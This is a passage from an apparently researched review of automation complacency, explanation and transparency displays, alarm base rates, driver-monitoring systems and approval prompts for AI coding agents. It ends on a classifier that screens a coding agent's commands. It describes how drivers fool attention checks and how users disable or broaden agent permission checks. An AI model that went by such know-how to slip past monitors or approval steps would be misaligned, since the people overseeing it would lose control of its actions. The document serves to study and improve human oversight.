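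This is a serious challenge to the psychological explanation, but it leaves open whether people checked too little at first. Whether someone counts as complacent also depends on the model's assumptions. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the plant example a more reliable controller justified fewer checks. Two researchers with different models of the task could therefore disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

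*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) used eye tracking to test whether people's attention depends on how reliable automation is. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally among the three, although the least reliable display needed the most attention if the displays were otherwise alike. Their detection of failures also hardly changed with reliability. If they had trusted the most reliable display more, one would expect them to have looked at it less. They may not have learned how the displays differed, or may have found it easier to keep checking them equally. Detection was worse under high workload, which fits the attention account. Participants also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false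 alarm, a miss gives a person no alert to check.

Recording eye movements shows where people looked, but not whether they looked at enough to judge the automation's advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, instead counted the information that people opened. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and participants tended not to open all of them. This measures checking much more directly than counting missed failures does. However, it still uses full verification as its standard, which by Moray's reasoning is not always worth the time.

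By the same reasoning, the Boeing 747 pilots in the 2007 eye-tracking study who seldom looked at the mode display were not necessarily complacent, because nobody had worked out how often they should have looked.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people attend less to what a machine does for them, giving the machine more to do should make its failures more harmful. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis, *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine takes over, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. Across the experiments, a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped less well when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect,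 because a taller tree falls harder. People were most likely to have this trouble with failures once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions.

The meta-analysis is evidence of a trade-off, but complacency is only one possible cause. An operator who checks a highly automated system as often as they should may still handle a failure badly, because their skills have faded or they need time to work out what the machine was doing.

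Jamieson and Skraaning disputed whether the trade-off occurs outside simplified laboratory tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reported that licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator did not show the predicted pattern. Such operators have long training and work in crews, with procedures and alarms that students in laboratory experiments lack. Any of these could offset the effects of automation. If they do, designers who avoid automation because of laboratory results may give up its benefits needlessly.

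Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in a paper whose title sums up their position, *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation fails after a period of working well. To test it, a study must compare routine work and automation failure at different degrees of automation, with enough crews to detect a difference. Simulator studies with licensed operators can rarely recruit many crews, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that no effect exists. Laboratory studies do not settle the question either, because they seldom include the crews and procedures that might protect a real plant. The trade-off is well supported for individuals doing simplified tasks, but its size in a control room is unknown.

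Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that researchers should distinguish broken components from problems caused by automation's interaction with the rest of the system or by people's misconceptions about the automation. On Asiana flight 214, the autothrottle worked as designed, but the pilot misunderstood what it would do. An experiment in which a computer misses a faulty gauge gives little evidence about how a higher degree of automation would have affected that crew.

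### Is complacency only a label?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into parts that researchers can study. An investigator who finds that a crew missed a signal can attribute this to complacency and then cite the missed signal as proof, so no evidence could count against the explanation. People then apply the term to accidents that have little in common except that somebody failed to notice something.

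The definition Singh and colleagues use is open to this criticism. If complacency is an inability to detect a malfunction, it cannot also explain why someone failed to detect one.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against this line of criticism, arguing that these concepts have their own measures and lead to testable predictions. The concept of complacency can be defended in a similar way. If detection in the 1993 experiment had been just as poor when the gauges were the only task, that would have counted against the attention account. Researchers can also measure checking separately from its consequences by counting the readings a person opens, so they can find that somebody checked too little even if nothing went wrong.

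Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have been less convincing. Gawron describes a 20-item questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which asks about attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. When Prinzel and colleagues tested 40 undergraduates, those with high scores were worse at both spotting automation failures and a manual tracking task. If they had neglected the automation to concentrate on the manual task, they should have tracked better, if anything. The scale also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so it may largely measure general absent-mindedness.

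These answers support the research concept better than the use of the word "complacency" in accident reports. Investigators rarely know where an operator looked, and almost never calculate how often the operator should have looked. The public record contains neither for the Patriot crews of 2003. Without this information, an investigator can still usefully describe what the operator checked, what else they were doing, and what their training and experience had led them to expect, but calling the operator complacent assigns blame without adding information.

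### Decision aids and AI

Recent work on decision aids raises the same problem of what to expect from an attentive person. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could fall without warning. Reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%. The experiment recorded when people first reported a change, over up to 100 trials. That timing gives researchers more information than a record of whether people noticed the change, and the trials without any loss show how often people report a change that has not happened.

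Even a perfect observer would find some of these changes hard to detect. If a 90% reliable aid falls to 85%, the expected number of errors in 100 trials rises from 10 to 15, but chance alone commonly moves the count by about three in either direction. After 20 trials, the expected number has risen only from two to three. Someone who has reported no change by then may be watching closely and sensibly waiting for more evidence.

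AI models can also fail by leaving something out, which gives the person checking them no visible error to catch. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 artificial radiology cases that combined a lung nodule with a second, dangerous finding. When prompted for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the second finding in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When prompted for all clinically significant findings, they mentioned it almost every time. These rates may not apply to current clinical products, because the cases were text descriptions made from templates, other language models judged the answers, and newer models have since overtaken those tested.

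Shin argues that such omissions could compound with complacency, but did not measure how clinicians check the output. In the experiment Shin cites in support, however, physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Over-reliance on advice may therefore have little to do with automation itself.

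The rule for worthwhile checks still applies to an AI's omissions, but d depends on what the clinician examines. Rereading the model's report on the nodule, however carefully, has almost no chance of revealing a collapsed lung that the report leaves out. To find it, the clinician has to look at the scan.

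## Does showing operators more about the automation make them check it less?

Showing operators more about an automated system can make checking quicker, so that they check more often, or it can reassure them that there is nothing to check. Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend more on whether operators can use the information to find an error than on how much of it the interface shows.

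### Levels of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. An agent in this model is software that observes its surroundings and acts or recommends actions to reach a goal. The model has three levels, one for each part of situation awareness. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues summarise level 1 as what the agent is trying to do, level 2 as why it does it, and level 3 as what should happen.

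| Information | SAT level | What a route-planning agent might show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | "Taking the northern detour" |
| Reasons | 2 | "Possible bomb on the main road" |
| Predictions | 3 | "Arrival 12 minutes late" |
| Confidence | 3 | "70% sure that the road is blocked" |
| Raw evidence | Partly 1 | The original reports about both roads |

The SAT model combines predictions and confidence in one level and has no separate level for raw evidence. Experiments based on it share both features. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of which used the SAT model. All 17 added information cumulatively, so people who saw an agent's predictions usually saw its plan and reasons too. When such a group does better, it is hard to tell which kind of information helped.

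### Reasons

Wright and colleagues isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. In their first experiment, 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to avoid hazards such as roadside bombs. Six were wrong because the original route was safe, as messages from a commander showed. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions. They had enough information to choose the route without the agent.

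One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a short reason, such as a potential bomb. The third group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how many of the six wrong suggestions each person accepted. This measure is closer to automation bias as defined earlier, because it records what people decided, not what they checked.

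The second experiment had the same three conditions and another 60 people, but the map now showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the original route. The agent also gave longer reasons, which listed the hazards on both routes and explained how it had weighed them.

| Average per person | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
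| First experiment: good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | about 0.7 | about 1.2 | about 0.7 |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

(The rejections in the first experiment follow from participants' total scores.)

In the first experiment, the group given a moderate amount of explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the group given the most, and the difference was statistically significant. The moderate group also made more correct decisions on average (15.7 against 14.7 out of 18), but that difference was not significant. In the second experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The claim that a moderate amount of explanation works best therefore rests mainly on one comparison between two groups of 20.

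The short reason helped because it identified the hazard, which made the check quicker. Someone who saw only "change route" had to work out which hazard the agent meant before looking for a message about it.

The effect of showing a report's age is harder to explain. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of eye movements, concludes that participants given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed. But the age added only a few characters to each message, and participants who saw it did not report a higher overall workload. The laboratory report's other suggestion, that the age was ambiguous, seems more plausible, since a participant who learns that a bomb report is four hours old still doesn't know whether the bomb is there.

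*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), an overview of the US Army's research, summarises the convoy work as showing that succinct explanations reduced misuse of the agent and superfluous information hurt performance. This summary fits the first experiment better than the second. Calling a report's age "superfluous" is also questionable, since an old report is a good reason to doubt a recommendation.

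The measure also has a weakness. Participants in the first experiment knew that the suggested detour was at least as safe as the original route, so a busy person could reasonably accept every suggestion, even if some detours were needless. This does not explain the differences between groups, which all had the same instructions, but it makes "complacent" a harsh word for those who accepted the most suggestions.

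Participants' ratings would have misled a designer. In the first experiment, participants rated the agent lowest for trust and usability in the middle condition, where they made the fewest mistakes, and higher in the two conditions where they more often accepted wrong suggestions.

### Raw evidence

Comparing the two groups that saw no reasons gives a rough test of showing people raw evidence, because the second group could see hazards on both routes. That group accepted 1.00 wrong suggestions on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But it also rejected 3.75 good suggestions, compared with about 0.7, and its total score was lower. People who could see the evidence relied more on their own judgement, whether or not it was better than the agent's.

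The comparison is only suggestive because the groups came from separate experiments, and the second task was harder because the detour could also be dangerous. In the second experiment, participants with less working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) accepted more wrong suggestions, although the relationship was weak. Raw evidence may help mainly when operators have enough time and attention to combine it.

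Participants gained little from the agent's reasons when they could see the evidence themselves. A designer who can show the original reports clearly may not need to explain how the agent interpreted them.

### Plans and predictions

The most direct evidence that transparency can reduce checking comes from a nuclear control-room simulator. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran there with licensed operators. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it was controlling. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the process and found the task less complex.

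In the third experiment, automation started up the whole plant from cold. In one condition, operators had extra displays showing the automation's previous, current and next steps. In the other, they had to work out the plant's state from its process readings. With the extra displays, operators verified less information, noticed fewer deviations and responded to faults no better.

Operators who verify less are not necessarily complacent, but these operators also noticed less, which suggests that they gave up some useful checks. A display of the plan shows what the automation is set to do or has recorded as done, and an operator can follow it closely without comparing it with the actual state of the plant.

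The three experiments do not show that plan displays always have this effect. The third differed from the first two in where it showed the information and in how much work the automation did, and either difference could have reduced checking. Where the information appears still matters in practice, because showing a valve's automatic activity beside the valve keeps the operator looking at the process.

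Showing operators predictions has also had mixed results. In experiments with simulated drones, people had better situation awareness when they could see the aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. In another experiment in the review, a robot announced that it had seen an obstacle and would turn. Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve awareness. Operators could compare the projected path with the aircraft's later movement, but most people could have guessed why the robot was turning.

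### The average effect of transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a trend towards better awareness and performance when operators were shown more about the automation, usually without more workload. The trend was clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised an agent, and weaker when they only watched it. The evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the task, and samples ranged from only 10 to 176 people.

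Later meta-analyses do not settle the question. Rajabiyazdi, who published a thesis on transparency at the University of Toronto in 2023, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, reached a more favourable result, which other researchers cite as evidence that transparency helps people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions. An average is of limited use here because a short reason in the convoy task and a plan display in the control room both count as transparency, yet they had opposite effects on how well people caught errors.

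Newer experiments also favour transparency. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports that people used automated advice more accurately and decided faster when the interface was more transparent. It found no added benefit from feedback meant to help them calibrate their trust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants an imperfect aid during simulated ship encounters. Participants who were told which features of an encounter the aid used to make its recommendations followed it more often and were better at avoiding collisions.

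Following an aid more often can improve results even if people detect its errors less well. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and people follow 70% of them without telling good from bad. They make 62 correct decisions by following 56 right recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If a new display leads them to follow 90%, they make 74 correct decisions, but they accept 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14. If a trial reported only the overall score, the display would look like a success, and it might be one unless the wrong recommendations are especially dangerous to follow.

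### Confidence

A display of an automated aid's confidence is supposed to make people check the aid less in some cases and more in others. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, instructor pilots in a simulator used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots saw a continually updated value for the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots who saw the updated value had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse an action that was not working.

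Confidence can have this benefit only if the aid is right more often when its confidence is higher. Suppose an aid labels about 70 of every 100 answers "sure" and the rest "unsure", and that 90% of the "sure" answers and 60% of the "unsure" ones are right.

| Aid's label | Cases | Right | Wrong | Errors found in every 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70 | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| Unsure | 30 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
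| All | 100 | 81 | 19 | About 2 |

An operator who has time to check 30 cases, and who catches every error in them, would find 12 of the 19 errors by checking the unsure cases but only about 6 by checking cases at random. If the labels were unrelated to accuracy, 19% of the cases under each label would be wrong, so checking the unsure ones would also find only about 6. The operator might still feel much safer about the cases marked "sure".

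Even good labels leave seven errors among the sure cases. Whether the operator should look for them depends on the stakes. By the earlier rule for worthwhile checks, and still assuming that every check works, an unsure case is worth checking if missing an error is more than 2.5 times as bad as having to make a check. A sure case is worth checking if missing an error is more than 10 times as bad. Between those two values, the operator should check only the unsure cases. Above 10 times, the operator should check every case, and the labels are useful only for deciding which to check first. A display that showed "sure" in a reassuring green would then encourage the operator to skip checks that are worth making.

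Designers can test an aid's confidence labels by grouping its past recommendations by label and counting how many in each group were right. They need to repeat the count once the aid is in use, because conditions can differ from those in testing. If a faulty sensor feeds both the recommendation and the confidence value, both may be wrong in the same cases.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose using such scores with language models as warnings rather than final judgements. Their system writes medication instructions for patients and uses automatic scores for readability and factual consistency to select which instructions must go to a human reviewer. The proposal has not yet been tested with users, and it depends on whether the instructions that skip review are actually the safer ones.

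### Explanations from AI aids

In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This was a setback for early hopes that explanations would help people reject bad advice. Jerry and colleagues cite the experiment when they warn that explanations can increase over-reliance.

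Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could instead help people catch an AI's mistakes. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. People accepted fewer wrong answers in hard mazes if the AI also drew its route, but the route made little difference in easy ones.

These results differ mainly because checking the AI's answer takes more effort in some cases than in others. Following a line through a maze takes much less work than solving the maze, and a line that crosses a wall is visibly wrong. An explanation of a review might highlight the words that support the AI's answer. Most reviews contain some words in favour of either answer, so the reader still has to read the whole text to know whether the highlighted words are representative. The highlighting makes the answer look better supported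 without making an error easier to find.

By the same rule, a useful explanation makes a check easier or more likely to reveal an error, while a merely persuasive one makes the operator think an error is less likely. The convoy agent's short reasons were useful in the same way as the explanations in the maze task, because participants could compare the hazard with the commander's messages.

People who oversee AI systems want to know more about them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake they expected from the AI, or to concentrate on borderline grades, and they asked to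 know more about what it could do and how it reached its decisions. The workshops recorded preferences, so they do not establish that this information would help people catch more errors. But the participants wanted it partly to decide what to check, which is a better use for an explanation than persuading them to accept a grade.

### What to show

The evidence supports a fairly narrow design rule. Interfaces should show information that lets operators check the automation against something outside it, with less effort than working out the answer themselves. Where possible, that information should appear beside the process it describes. Before adding more information, designers should test whether it leads operators to accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones.

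The convoy agent's messages could follow this rule with one more line. When the display shows only "Change route: possible bomb at the bridge, reported 4 hours ago", the operator has to remember or search for anything that contradicts it. The software could find the commander's latest message about the same place and show it underneath: "Commander, 1 hour ago: bridge clear". It would not have to decide which message was right. The age of the agent's information seemed to confuse participants in the first experiment, but with this line the operator could compare it with the age of the commander's message and see at once that the agent's information was out of date.

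## Can alerts, attention checks and approval prompts keep operators engaged?

Contrary evidence on a screen helps only if the operator reads it. If designers cannot count on that, they can add an alarm, monitor the operator's attention, give some of the work back to the operator, or make the automation wait for approval. All of these require the operator to respond, but people can learn to respond without paying the attention the designer wanted.

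### Alarms and base rates

Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of normal periods, and one period in 1,000 contains a fault. In 100,000 periods, this happens:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 periods with a fault | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 normal periods | 999 | 98,901 |

The alarm sounds 1,098 times and is right 99 times, or about 9% of the time. An operator who investigates every alarm finds nothing about ten times for each real fault. In general:

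share of alarms that are right = h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where h is the share of faults the alarm catches, f is the share of normal periods in which it sounds falsely, and b is the share of periods that contain a fault. When faults are rare, f matters far more than h. An alarm that caught every fault would still be right only 9% of the time, but cutting the false alarms to 0.1% of normal periods would raise the figure to 50%. If engineers made the plant ten times as reliable and left the alarm alone, only 1% of alarms would be right.

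The alarm is much more reliable when it is silent. Only one silent period in about 99,000 contains a fault, so the operator has good reason to stop watching the process until the alarm sounds.

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving the process alone when it does not. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, so that operators respond late or not at all. Misses should reduce reliance, so that operators go back to watching the raw readings and have less time for other work. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall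 performance more.

False alarms do not always make people ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision alerts from US air traffic control centres in 2009. Close to half were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no less likely to. Controllers can check an alert against the traffic on their own screens, and they had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert came. A false alarm probably does less damage when checking it takes a glance than when it takes a walk across a plant.

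Designers who cannot reduce both misses and false alarms have to trade one for the other. Ford's adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors could mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that sudden needless braking would endanger surrounding traffic. This is a reasonable concern, but drivers could have allowed for the misses only if they had known about them, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the restriction.

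Graded alarms soften the trade-off by showing how likely a fault is. Suppose the alarm in the example had two levels, with red reserved for the strongest evidence:

| | Real faults | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Amber | 19 | 949 | 2% |

The totals are the same as before, but an operator can now respond to a red alarm at once and wait a moment before checking an amber one. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested such alarms, which they called likelihood alarm displays, on people who were also doing a tracking task. They found that the displays could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load. The danger is that operators may start to ignore amber alarms, which in this example would make them miss 19 more faults in every 100.

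### Checking that drivers are paying attention

In an attention check, the machine monitors the operator. Cars that steer themselves within a lane and control their own speed, but need constant supervision, mostly do this with either a sensor in the steering column, which detects the small forces a driver's hands apply to the wheel, or a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Steering force is poor evidence of attention, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message. A camera is more direct, but it records where the eyes point, and designers still have to decide what pattern of looking counts as attentive.

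In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, describes 14 people, all new to such systems, who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to the press report *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's steering and speed control system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. Many soon learned the timing of the reminders. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

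The fast responses and few escalations show little about whether the drivers watched the road, though a warning system could report them as a success.

The institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied Pilot Assist, Volvo's equivalent. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed groups of ten, ten and nine drivers for four weeks. Some drivers became more distracted as they grew used to the system. The third group was distracted from the start, and continued to be distracted for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist. In an earlier trial, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. All these samples were small. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation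 on, perhaps on the easiest stretches of road, but that choice does not easily explain why distraction increased over several weeks.

#### Tesla's recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the remedy, a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering function on and off, added checks when drivers engaged it, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. The update came with a written summary that drivers could skip, but no training.

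Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from preliminary tests. It also notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars, with no mileage given, cannot show whether the update made driving safer or more dangerous. The tests are more informative. According to the agency's letter to Tesla, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency could find no difference in when warnings began before and after the update if the cabin camera was covered.

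By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how many drivers watch the road. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Secretary whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot establish how common this is, but each one, if genuine, shows a car still moving with a driver who could not have been supervising it.

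#### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise has a camera on the steering column and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In early 2024, two Mach-Es in this mode struck stationary vehicles at night, killing three people, and neither driver had braked or steered.

In the San Antonio crash, the camera system recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
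|---|---|
| Central touchscreen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central touchscreen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central touchscreen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Ford's software warned drivers after they looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The driver watched the road for one second in five, and the software still counted him as attentive. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

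The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The software recorded her as facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but its one image of her showed a rectangular object in her hand, probably a phone. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The software consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

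Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | A fraction of a second | 2 seconds |
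| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | System must detect it |

By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver exceeded the ten-second limit, so a system built to these criteria would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at some point. Another warning may not have helped, because he had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and went back to the touchscreen after the second. The Philadelphia driver had received a warning 26 seconds before her crash.

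European Union rules have required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for these systems when the NTSB reported in March 2026. The board asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

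The board also pointed to a different approach, letting the driver share the steering with the car. Research it cites found that this kept the car less precisely in the centre of its lane but kept drivers more engaged. Sharing the steering gives the driver something to do, so the designer has less need to infer attention from where the driver looks or whether they nudge the wheel.

### Handing tasks back

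Adaptive automation moves tasks between the computer and the operator during the work. A computer might hand back a task on a schedule, or only when the operator's monitoring has declined. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested both versions in three half-hour sessions on a flight simulation much like that of the 1993 complacency experiment. A computer again monitored the gauges, and all groups detected few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then took over the gauges for ten minutes, as did those in another group whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. After the computer resumed the task, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

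The benefit could have come from practice at reading the gauges or from a reminder to watch them, and the experiment does not separate the two. It also lasted only another 40 minutes, too short to show how often an operator on a long shift would need a turn at manual control. Handing over control only when an operator performs poorly saves work for people who are monitoring well. But this requires measuring their monitoring continuously, and outside a laboratory nobody knows until later when the automation has missed something.

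Handing a task back to the operator adds work, possibly at a busy moment, and creates another mode to lose track of. On Asiana flight 214, nobody was controlling the airspeed because the pilot thought the autothrottle was, and a system that reassigned tasks by itself would create more chances for that mistake. A scheduled handover that the operator has to accept is safer in this respect than one the computer triggers whenever it calculates that a handover would help.

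### Planted test items

Airport X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, so software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons and explosives to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one of these threats is told at once that it was artificial, and the software records the ones screeners miss. Screeners therefore get regular practice, feedback on their mistakes and a reason to think the next bag might contain a threat.

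People miss more targets in a visual search when they expect targets to be rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers a search task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many such misses happen because people get used to answering "no" and do so by mistake. In their study, most of the extra misses disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. Wolfe and his colleagues replied with experiments in which correction did not remove the effect. They also found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, a remedy similar to planting, helped people to keep finding rare targets afterwards.

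The improvement comes mainly from people being more willing to say "yes", so they also report more threats that are not there. In an airport, this means more bag searches and longer queues.

If software plants a threat in one bag in 100 and a real bomb turns up in one bag in ten million, a screener who sees a bomb can be almost certain it is artificial. The system must therefore reveal a planted item immediately, so that screeners don't have to guess whether it is real. The score is useful only if the planted threats look like those a real attacker would use and have no edges that give them away.

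Planting false images suits baggage screening better than most other jobs, because a screener who acts on one causes only an unnecessary bag search. A reactor operator who acted on a planted fault could shut down a healthy plant. Such faults can be presented safely in a simulator, but operators there know they are being tested.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete files or publish passwords, so developers have often made their agents ask first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This is management by consent, in which nothing happens without the operator's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens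 when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users accept 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not by itself show that they are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless and useful. A test that a research company ran for Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

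Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, would produce such a fall. It may explain only part of it, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, so developers may do better with their own projects. Still, even early in a session, five out of six testers approved a command they should have refused.

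Many users had avoided the prompts altogether. A safeguard that interrupts people dozens of times a day gives them a strong reason to disable it. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

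Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier, a program that sorts commands into those that may run and those it should block. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

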